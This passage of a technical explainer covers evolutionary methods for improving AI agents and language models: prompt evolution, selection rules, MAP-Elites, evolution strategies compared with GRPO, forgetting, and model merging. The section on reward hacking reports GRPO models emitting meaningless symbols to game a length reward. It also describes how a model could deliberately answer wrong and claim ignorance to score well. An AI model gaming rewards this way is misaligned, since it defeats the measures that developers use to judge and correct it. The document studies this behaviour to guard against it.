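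A larger validation set gives more reliable scores, but it leaves less of the budget for new candidates. Hu and Tang studied this trade-off with GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which evolves prompts by having a language model read records of a system's attempts and rewrite its instructions. On a task of sorting questions by type, the measured gain with 16 validation questions was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. With 256 questions, the measured gain was nearly right, but the real gain was no larger than with 16. In longer runs, GEPA built a pool of 91 programs with the smaller set and 9 with the larger one.

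A larger set did help MIPROv2, which chooses among a fixed number of proposed instructions. Its real gain on the same task was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. A small validation set may therefore be enough for a search that can use the evaluations it saves to try many more designs, as long as the developer reports a score on questions the search hasn't used.

Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a change: requiring a statistically significant improvement, confirming each winner on the other half of the selection questions, and adjusting for how often earlier changes had helped. Over complete runs, none of these beat keeping whatever scored higher. The significance test rejected so many real improvements that it lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points in the two question-sorting experiments.

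### Cheaper ways to score

A short test is enough to reject many candidates. GEPA first runs a new prompt and its parent on a small batch of training tasks, and gives the new prompt the full validation test only if it scores higher than its parent. If the small batch has 8 tasks, the full test has 128, and 10 of 30 candidates pass the first stage, the search needs 1,760 runs, compared with 3,840 if every candidate took the full test.

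Such a short test often misses small differences. Suppose the parent is right 50 percent of the time and the child 60 percent, and their results on a given task are unrelated. On a test of 8 tasks, the child outscores the parent only 56 percent of the time. A child that is only as good as its parent does so 40 percent of the time. Short tests are better at catching broken candidates. Dai and colleagues have another language model check a few answers from each new model and reject any model that produces gibberish. Leaving out this check lowered their final results by 2.5 points with a group of three models and 1.2 points with a group of eight.

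Another way to save money is to predict a candidate's score. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, AAAI-26 conference) reports that testing one simple agent on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulator, costs about $60. The paper's system describes an agent by its workflow (the order of its model calls), memory, tool use and planning. A predictor then estimates the agent's score from this description and the task.

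To train the predictor, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on 220 scored examples. The first examples included every pair of options for the four parts at least once, so that the predictor could learn how the parts affect each other. Later ones came from both promising and apparently poor regions of the search space.

The search then works as follows.

1. It chooses a parent, favoring agents with high scores and those whose scores the predictor got wrong. Some of the choice is random.
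2. Recombination replaces one part with an alternative from a pool of existing parts.
3. Mutation has a language model write a new version of a part.
4. Refinement makes smaller changes, such as editing a prompt, in response to failures.
5. The resulting agent takes the real test, and its score joins the record that guides later choices.

Steps 2 to 4 each produce several versions, and the predictor chooses which one goes on to the next step. The search therefore runs one real test for every three batches of designs.

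Li and colleagues let each search method test up to 60 agents. AgentSwift found the best agent on all seven benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini, its agent completed 80.6 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.1 percent for the agent found by AgentSquare, the best competing method. Its lead was smaller on the other benchmarks, including a mathematics benchmark (62.8 against 59.7 percent) and travel planning (57.3 against 55.3 percent).

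The predictor ranked agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between predicted and measured scores (1 would be a perfect ranking). GPT-4o, given a few examples, reached 0.77. However, the test set contained only about 22 of the 220 examples. The predictor's typical error was about 7.5 points, roughly the standard error of a real 45-question test for an agent that gets half the questions right. Its predictions are useful and cost almost nothing, but the errors may not be random. For example, if the predictor overrates some type of memory, a search guided by it will keep adding that type. Running real tests on the surviving agents limits the effect of such errors.

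The 220 training examples also needed real tests, more than the limit of 60 agents allows. The savings are clearer if a developer can reuse the predictor. On a tool-use benchmark that wasn't in its training data, 30 new examples brought its accuracy close to that of a predictor trained on the full set.

### Four ways to choose parents

The selection rule determines how the search uses the candidates' scores. The results below are for four invented subagents on six tests, where 1 means a pass.

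| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Total | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 40,000 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20,000 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30,000 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25,000 |

**Tournament selection** draws a few candidates at random and makes the one with the highest total a parent. With two candidates per tournament, there are six possible pairs. G wins three of them, H two, J one and K none, so their chances of becoming a parent in each tournament are 50, 33, 17 and 0 percent. Larger tournaments favor the top candidate more. With three candidates, G wins 75 percent of the time and H wins the rest.

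**Elitism** copies the best candidate, or the best few, into the next generation unchanged. G would survive even if all its offspring were worse. Developers often combine elitism with a separate rule for choosing parents.

The drawback is that the search also keeps lucky scores. The winner in the earlier case has a true accuracy of 50 percent but scored 59 percent. A challenger with a true accuracy of 55 percent, tested on its own 128 questions, has only an 18 percent chance of beating that score. If the search retests the old winner on fresh questions and uses the new score, the challenger's chance of winning rises to 79 percent. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their results are consistent with it, although they didn't isolate it from other causes.

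**Lexicase selection** chooses each parent by looking at the tests one at a time. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes the procedure. The search shuffles the tests, keeps only the candidates that did best on the first one, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the tests run out. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the tests for each new parent.

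In the example, K becomes a parent whenever test 6 comes first, which happens one time in six. G wins the rest of the time. H never wins, because G passes every test that H passes and one more. Lexicase gives K a chance to pass on a skill that no other candidate has, even though K has the worst total. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) found that the method often chose candidates with poor totals, especially early in a search, and moved toward candidates with better totals later.

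With N parents and T tests, the extra comparisons can make the number of steps grow with TN², compared with TN for tournaments, according to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017). In practice, only one candidate is usually left long before all the tests have been used. The steps also take little compute compared with running a language model. Noise is a bigger concern for agents, since one lucky pass on test 6 would be enough to make K a parent. Running each test several times reduces that risk.

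**Pareto selection** compares candidates on several aims without combining their scores into one number. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. If the aims are a high total and low token use, H dominates J and K. G has a higher total than H but uses more tokens, so G and H are both on the front. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) uses this rule with three aims: task success, token cost and speed.

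The front becomes less selective with more aims. Among 30 candidates whose results on different aims are unrelated, the expected number on the front is 4 with two aims, 9 with three and 14 with four. Turning some aims into fixed requirements, such as a maximum cost, is usually better than using them all to define the front.

GEPA applies the Pareto idea to individual validation tasks. It finds the candidates with the best result on each task, removes those that another candidate dominates, and chooses among the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best. In the example, G has five chances in six of being chosen and K has one in six, the same as under lexicase selection.

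Some evidence suggests that the top scorer isn't always the best parent. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods to evolve two agent programs on two benchmarks, producing 16 agents. Each solved some new tasks but no longer solved others that the original agent had solved at least once in eight attempts. One agent lost ten such tasks even though its average success rate rose by 5.2 points. The researchers also generated offspring from different agents in four of the resulting pools. In all four, an agent other than the top scorer produced the largest average improvement.

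### Why populations lose variety

Selection removes variety quickly. Suppose 30 different candidates have fixed scores, tournaments of two choose the parents, and each parent produces an exact copy of itself. If copies of the best candidate make up a share p of the population, their expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)², because a copy wins every tournament with at least one copy in it. Starting from one in 30, their share reaches about 42 percent after four generations, 66 percent after five and 99 percent after seven.

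Mutation adds new differences, but after a few generations most are small changes to the same design. If the winner's lead came from luck, the search has also discarded better designs. NEAT slows this loss of variety by dividing the population into species, and other methods reward candidates for being different.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced a more direct solution, called MAP-Elites. The developer chooses a few features that describe a candidate and divides their possible values into cells, or niches. The search keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. Suppose the features are token use and the number of sources that a research subagent consults:

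| | One source | Two or more sources |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 tokens | 48% | Empty |
| 20,000 tokens or more | 61% | 71% |

To make a new candidate, the search picks an occupied cell at random and changes the candidate in it, sometimes by crossing it with another. It then measures the new candidate's score and features. A candidate that uses 15,000 tokens, consults two sources and scores 40 percent fills the empty cell, even though it has the lowest score. One that uses 30,000 tokens, consults one source and scores 60 percent is discarded, because the candidate already in its cell scored 61 percent.

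Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel image. The features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or an earlier method that also rewarded variety. It also found better networks overall than the ordinary algorithm, which sought only the highest score. The ancestors of successful networks often came from distant parts of the map, which suggests that mediocre designs in one cell can lead to good designs in another. The results were preliminary, and they came from a problem where following the highest score tends to lead to a dead end.

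Noise is a serious problem for MAP-Elites because candidates compete separately in each cell, and a lucky score can win any cell. A lucky run can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) reports a search that tested each candidate once and filled 2,937 cells. When the researchers tested the occupants 20 more times and sorted them again, only 823 cells, or 28 percent, still had an occupant. Part of this loss was unavoidable because many candidates moved to new cells and the search could not refill the old ones.

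The most widely used remedy, according to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), is to test every candidate several times before admitting it. But *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) found that this worked surprisingly badly in simulated robot tasks. It kept out new designs that were still unreliable but might have had good descendants. Methods that admitted candidates easily and kept testing them afterward did better. Wang and colleagues similarly found that stricter admission could discard useful agents. Together with Hu and Tang's results, these findings favor admitting candidates easily while being strict about the score that the developer finally reports.

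### Evolving the tasks along with the models

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as candidates learn to solve them. MAP-Elites also requires the developer to decide in advance which differences matter. Dai and colleagues at Sakana AI address both problems with AC/DC, which evolves a population of language models together with the tasks that test them.

The search starts with at least three versions of the same base model, such as a general assistant, a programming specialist and a mathematics specialist. In each of 50 generations, it makes eight new models by blending the weights of two parents and adding noise, and keeps up to 16 models as possible parents. It tests the models on up to 250 active tasks, each with a question, an answer and a short program that scores responses.

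Every five generations, a language model with 72 billion weights writes new tasks based on the old ones. It makes a task harder if most models pass it and easier if most fail, or it changes the task into something new. A separate check removes tasks too similar to existing ones. The task-writing model must also try to solve its own task, which exposes errors in the scoring program. If no model in the population can solve a new task, the search goes back to the task that the new one was based on.

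To choose which models survive, AC/DC records which tasks each one passes. It keeps the model with the best overall score and ranks each of the others by the tasks it solves that better models can't, with harder tasks counting for more. In the earlier example, K would rank second because only it passes test 6. After the last generation, the search selects a group of three or eight models that together solve as many of the generated tasks as possible.

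Dai and colleagues tested these groups on eight benchmarks in general knowledge, science, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Their main measure was coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. By this measure, groups of eight beat a much larger model from the same family by 10.2 points on average, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 3.0 points. But each group had eight attempts at each question, while the larger models had only one.

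A fairer comparison gives the original general assistant eight attempts too. The table shows AC/DC's lead in percentage points, first in coverage and then when an automatic judge chose one answer from the eight.

| Model family | Lead in coverage | Lead with one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.0 | +7.9 |

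AC/DC's average lead in coverage is 2.0 points, but only 0.4 points across the three Qwen families. About half of its lead in the DeepSeek family comes from one mathematics benchmark, on which AC/DC covered 64.0 percent of the questions and the general assistant 34.9 percent. AC/DC started with a mathematics specialist in its population, while the comparison used only the general assistant. When each group's answers were reduced to one, GPT-4o still scored higher than all four groups.

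The evidence that evolving the tasks helps is stronger than the evidence that AC/DC beats repeated attempts. Groups of eight covered 3.6 points more when the tasks evolved than when the search used a fixed set of generated tasks. AC/DC reached 69.0 percent coverage, compared with 66.5 and 65.4 percent for two earlier methods that preserve variety, even though only those two trained directly for the benchmarks. In a small study, three expert reviewers judged 97.8 percent of the generated tasks correct and 68.9 percent unlike those in standard benchmarks.

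Some of the models did specialize. One answered chemistry questions that no other member of its group could, although it wasn't the most accurate overall. Blending mostly recombines skills that the starting models already have, which limits how far the models can specialize. The method also depends on starting models whose weights blend well, and the weights of heavily fine-tuned models often don't.

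## Evolving a network's weights without gradients

AC/DC mostly blends existing skills, but an evolution strategy (ES) can train a skill further because it adjusts all of a single network's weights to raise its score.

### The update rule

Let θ be the network's full list of weights. Each generation has four steps.

1. Draw N sets of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N. Each set has one number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
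2. Build N candidates, θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise, and score each one to get Rᵢ.
3. Standardize the scores: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

A candidate with an above-average score moves the weights θ in the direction of its noise, and one with a below-average score moves them in the opposite direction. The search then discards all the candidates and draws new noise around the updated θ, whereas in a genetic algorithm some candidates would survive.

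Here is one invented generation for a network with two weights.

| Candidate | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 8 | −1 |

Multiplying each candidate's noise by its Z and averaging gives 0.5 for weight 1 and −0.15 for weight 2. With α = 0.05, weight 1 rises by 0.025 and weight 2 falls by 0.0075. Both high scorers had raised weight 1, but they had moved weight 2 in opposite directions, so weight 2 hardly changes. With only four candidates, even that small change may be due to chance.

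The rule also works when the score has no slope. Suppose a network passes a test only if one of its weights exceeds 1, and that weight is now 0.9. A tiny change to the weight doesn't affect the score, so the derivative is zero. But with σ = 0.1, about 16 percent of the candidates land above 1 and pass, and the update raises the weight toward theirs. This works because the candidates' average score rises gradually as the weight increases, even though the score itself jumps at 1.

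Standardizing the scores keeps the steps the same size whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 100. Ba, Zheng and colleagues compared versions of the method in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and found standardizing to be a key ingredient. But if the scores differ only by luck, standardizing scales those differences up to the size of real ones, and the weights keep moving when there is nothing to learn.

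### Making it fit in memory

Training by backpropagation has to keep the network's intermediate results and gradients in memory, and usually running averages of past gradients too. An evolution strategy needs none of these, but storing the noise can take a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion weights occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 30 full sets of noise would take another 420 gigabytes.

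Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, store random seeds instead. A seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. For each candidate, their program sets the seed, adds noise to the model one layer at a time, and runs the model. It then resets the seed and subtracts the same noise. The only extra memory it needs is for a temporary copy of one layer. To update the weights, the program regenerates each set of noise and adds it in proportion to Z. Machines that test candidates in parallel only need to exchange seeds and scores.

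The candidates also always generate the most probable next token, so differences in score come from the weights and not from random choices of wording.

Evolution strategies are usually compared with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that has a model answer each question several times and makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely. An older method, PPO, also trains a second model to predict rewards. In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured the graphics memory used by their own variant of evolution strategies, which needs no more memory than the plain version. On average, the variant used a tenth as much as GRPO and an eighteenth as much as PPO, which needed 314 gibibytes to train a model with 8 billion weights.

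### Low-rank noise

Speed is harder to fix. When many requests use the same weights, a graphics processor loads each weight once and uses it for all of them. When candidates have different weights, it must load each candidate's weights separately, and it spends most of its time moving data through memory.

EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, restores it by giving the noise a simpler structure. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns. The noise is

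E = ABᵀ / √r

and a candidate's output for an input x is

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx)

All candidates can share the efficient multiplication by W, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. With r = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per candidate instead of 16.8 million. The arithmetic is the same as for serving many adapters from one base model. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up for large populations of models with billions of weights, reaching 91 percent of the speed of running the model alone.

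Each candidate's noise matrix has rank r, but the update adds up the noise of N candidates, so its rank can reach Nr, up to the full rank of W. The final change is therefore not limited to low rank, as it would be with a low-rank adapter.

Noise of rank one still looks like a severe restriction, since each candidate can explore only a sliver of the possible changes. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out the cost. When the score varies in a straight line with the weights, low-rank noise raises the variance of the estimated gradient from mn + 1 to

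mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

in units of the squared gradient divided by N. For r = 1 and m = n = 4,096, the increase is 0.098 percent. They also constructed a curved score function on which rank-one noise drives the weights away from the best point, so the method has no general guarantee. In their language model experiments, rank eight gave no reproducible gain over rank one and made each update 12 to 25 percent slower. The size of the noise mattered far more: raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100 percent in the two smaller models they tested.

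They also found that the released EGGROLL program wastes effort by running the model twice for each set of noise, once adding it and once subtracting it. Their variant runs the model once and compares the score with the average of the other candidates. In the same training time, a model with 8 billion weights reached 80.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.9 percent using the released program. A model with 14 billion weights reached 79.1 percent, compared with 71.2. The gain came from using the saved runs for more updates. Using them to test twice as many sets of noise per update roughly halved the error in each update, but made no statistically detectable difference to final performance in 13 of 14 settings.

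Populations can be very large when each candidate takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on one graphics processor, with up to 1,048,576 candidates per update. All of its weights were 8-bit integers, which backpropagation can't adjust directly. The model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain gradient descent. But the evolved model used about 180 times as many processor-hours, and plain gradient descent is a weak way to train a transformer. The result is evidence that the method can train unusual networks, but it doesn't show that the method is preferable for ordinary ones.

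### Results on language models

Qiu and colleagues evolved every weight in models of up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 candidates per generation. Earlier work had used more than a thousand for far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, better of two settings | ES |
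|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The researchers used the same settings for every ES run but tuned GRPO separately for each model. These figures come from the first version of the paper, from September 2025. A revised version with two more authors has since appeared.

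Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage for ES, or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' ES program against a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, Llama-3.2-1B reached 15.2 percent with ES, close to the 16.8 percent Qiu and colleagues had reported. With GRPO it reached 37.6 percent, while Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs had reached no more than 14.5 percent. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO led by 56.4 to 53.0 percent. Much of the original advantage may therefore reflect a weak GRPO baseline.

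Sun and colleagues objected that Qiu and colleagues had trained on just 200 examples, and used the standard GSM8K training set instead. Averaged over their models, ES scored 76.0 percent and GRPO 78.3. Their variant, ESSAM, closed the gap by first moving the weights slightly against the update and then measuring a new update from there. This steers the search toward solutions that still work when the weights shift, but it needs two populations per generation.

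Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, training a separate copy for each of four tasks.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

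By their estimate, 100 ES updates took 3.7 times as much computation as the GRPO run, and 300 updates took 11 times as much. ES can match GRPO's accuracy, but its main advantages are lower memory use and simplicity, not less computation.

### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claimed that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of that length scored as well as a correct one.

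GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behavior stopped this. The researchers saw no hacking in the ES runs, which had no such penalty. ES outputs also stayed closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. At an average reward of about 0.91 to 0.92, the divergence was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO.

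Their explanation is that ES improves the average score of many models with similar weights. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights fails for most of these models, so it adds little to the average. GRPO samples one token at a time, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that happens to score well.

The explanation is plausible, but it would not cover a trick that works throughout the cloud, and the evidence comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, treat hacking under ES as a real risk. They wanted a model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. They warn that a model rewarded only for accurate predictions could deliberately answer every question wrong and always say that it didn't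 know, so they also rewarded correct answers.

### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues found the most striking difference between ES and GRPO in the weights. They measured the total change as the square root of the sum of every weight's squared change. After 100 updates on Countdown, it was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. ES changed nearly every weight, while GRPO left 88 percent almost unchanged.

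Nearly all of this movement is random, and a short calculation predicts its size. Suppose a particular weight has no effect on the score. Its noise is then unrelated to Z, and the update adds (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ to it. The squares of the N standardized scores average 1, so this sum has a variance of N, and the weight's change has a variance of α²/N. Adding up d weights gives α²d/N for one update. Random steps in different updates are unrelated, so their squares add as well, and after T updates

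squared change ≈ α²dT/N

The Countdown run had α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30:

0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500

The square root is 86.6, within 1 percent of the measured 87.28. The formula has no adjustable constants and assumes that no weight matters to the task. In longer runs of 500 updates, the squared change grew at 96.4 percent of the predicted rate in Qwen3-4B and 102.4 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

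The model still learns because the useful steps add up while the random ones mostly cancel. In Hoy and colleagues' theory, the average step toward a higher score is at most α long. A hundred steps move the weights at most 0.075 in the useful direction, which is less than a thousandth of the total change. But each candidate's noise typically moves it by only σ, or 0.0015, in that direction, so 0.075 is 50 times the difference the search uses to tell good candidates from bad. In any one useless direction, the weights end up only about 0.0014 from where they started, but the total change is large because there are about four billion such directions.

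The same numbers may explain why so much movement does little harm to the trained task. Each candidate lies a distance of σ√d, or about 95, from the center. The search can work only if models at that distance still function well enough for their scores to be informative. The center moved 87 in 100 updates, which is less than the distance between the starting center and the first generation of candidates. If the weights drift in a direction that hurts the task, scores begin to depend on that direction and later updates push the weights back.

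Hoy and colleagues tested this account by mixing the final ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 percent. Accuracy on the trained tasks stayed close to, or above, a straight line between the two models' accuracies. They found no region of bad models between the two, even though the models lay far apart and the two methods had changed the weights in almost unrelated directions.

### Forgetting

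The scores counteract only the harm that they measure, so random drift can slowly wear away abilities that the training task doesn't use.

Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES updates per task, and tracked its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The score started at 77.5 percent. The predicted changes below come from the random-walk formula.

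| Tasks completed | Predicted weight change, ES | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 123 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 174 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

After one task, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO but had lost no more general knowledge; the gap in general knowledge appeared later. ES also changed the model's answers more on tasks it wasn't being trained on. Training on mathematics shifted its output on chemistry questions by a median KL divergence of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the change on other tasks was 53 percent of the change on the trained task for ES and 23 percent for GRPO, although the ES runs varied widely. ES did better on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where its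 model gained 2.2 points over the four tasks and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Performance on earlier tasks also fell, most clearly in a single run on Llama-3.2-3B. Its Countdown accuracy was 37.4 percent after ES training on that task, but fell to 20.3 percent after training on three more tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8 to 40.3 percent.

Abdi and colleagues found that a model can lose an earlier ability while ES trains it on a single task. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of a passage. Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 ES updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO. They tested forgetting on only one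 model and one earlier ability, so the size of the loss may differ in other cases.

Ba and colleagues dispute that large changes cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the changes, the largest ones, accounted for the gains on the trained task, and that other abilities largely survived with suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. Both earlier teams used only 200 examples per task, but they used the same number in their GRPO runs, which caused much less forgetting, so a small training set can't be the whole explanation. The size of the change can't be either, because each task in the table added about the same amount to the squared change, yet MMLU fell by 1.6 points in the chemistry stage and 0.5 in the Countdown stage.

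The formula does show how to limit the drift while the dispute continues.

- **Stop early.** A quarter as many updates halves the change. Updates after the score has leveled off add drift and nothing else.
- **Use more candidates.** With 1,024 instead of 30 and the same step size, the predicted change falls from 87 to 15. EGGROLL's noise has the same variance per weight as ordinary noise, so it doesn't reduce drift by itself, but it makes such populations affordable.
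- **Evolve fewer weights.** Restricting the search to an adapter shrinks d from billions to millions and leaves the base model intact, so removing the adapter undoes any forgetting.

A developer should also include some tests of unrelated abilities in the validation set, because the training score gives no warning of their loss.

### When to choose an evolution strategy

Limited memory is the clearest reason to train without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to train a model with 14 billion weights in a setup where GRPO needed too much memory to be feasible. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had risen from 7 to 33 percent. Adjusting another model with ES after its weights had been compressed to 8-bit integers restored some of the mathematical ability lost to compression.

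ES also suits scores that depend on several separate runs of a model. Park and colleagues ask a model a factual question and then, in a fresh conversation, ask whether it knows the answer. If the model says it knows, it earns 2 points if its answer was correct and none if it was wrong. If it says it doesn't know, it earns 1 point regardless of its answer. ES can score each candidate on both conversations together, whereas reinforcement learning has to divide the credit between them. They measured self-knowledge with d′, which is 0 when a model's claims to know are unrelated to whether it is right and about 1 for moderate ability. Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

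A third case is a component that gets several attempts at each task, with some way of checking them. Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same computation and counted how often at least one of K answers was correct. GRPO improved more on single answers. With 16 and 32 answers, ES did better on average, and after training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the untrained model at both sizes in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few ways of solving a problem, so extra attempts repeat the same mistakes, while ES kept more variety.

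GRPO is usually the better choice when the hardware can run it and a component gets only one attempt. It is also safer for a model that must learn one task after another, because drift under ES builds up with every update. This drift leaves small changes throughout the network, which make it harder to inspect later. Forgetting matters less in a subagent with one narrow job, if its tests cover everything the job requires.

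## Recombining trained networks by merging

After training, the weights of Hoy and colleagues' two versions of one model were far apart, yet every blend they tried still worked, probably because both versions had started from the same base. A shared base probably also explains why a developer can often merge two specialist models, trained by different teams for different jobs, into a working one without further training.

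### Why a shared base matters

Networks that start from different random weights have no common order for their neurons, so crossing them runs into the competing conventions problem. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly. A neuron in one fine-tuned model therefore has much the same function as the neuron in the same position in another.

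Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared base the most important condition for blending language models. They also give a limit on the error of an average of two models:

E(average) ≤ ½E(parent 1) + ½E(parent 2) + (L/8) · d²

E is a model's error, d is the distance between the parents' weights, and L measures how sharply the error curves. Halving the distance cuts the last term to a quarter. But the formula only limits the child's error relative to the average of its parents' errors, so the child can still be worse than the better parent. For example, if the parents' errors on mathematics are 1 and 3, the child's could be 2 even if the last term were zero. The limit is also a worst case, so models that lie far apart may still merge well.

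The usual crossover formula works with each parent's change from the base:

child = base + λ₁ · (parent₁ − base) + λ₂ · (parent₂ − base) + …

Researchers call each difference a task vector and call this way of combining them task arithmetic. The mixing weights λ set how much of each change the child gets. With two parents and both weights at ½, the child is the plain average of the parents.

The mixing weights don't have to add up to 1. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, merged text-only specialists into models that also take images. In most cases, forcing the two weights to add up to 1 left the best available score unchanged or lowered it by only a few percent, but in one case it lowered the score by 25 percent.

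If the parents are adapters, each parent's weight change is a product, γBA, and the developer should average these products. Averaging the A and B matrices separately gives a different child, because multiplying the averages also multiplies each parent's B by the other parent's A.

### Interference and TIES

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) describes two ways in which parents interfere with each other. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter to the task, and averaging these small changes with another parent's important change shrinks the important one. Parents may also change the same weight in opposite directions, so that their changes partly cancel. Such conflicts occur even with two parents and become more common with more.

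TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", has three steps.

1. Trim each parent's changes, keeping only the largest and resetting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total decides whether the weight will rise or fall.
3. Average the remaining changes that have this sign, and ignore the others.

The method then multiplies the result by a single λ and adds it to the base. The invented example below has three parents and four weights. Trimming keeps each parent's two largest changes, and λ is 1.

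| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent P | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Parent Q | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Parent R | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Plain average | +0.30 | +0.23 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| TIES | +0.90 | +0.70 | +0.55 | −0.80 |

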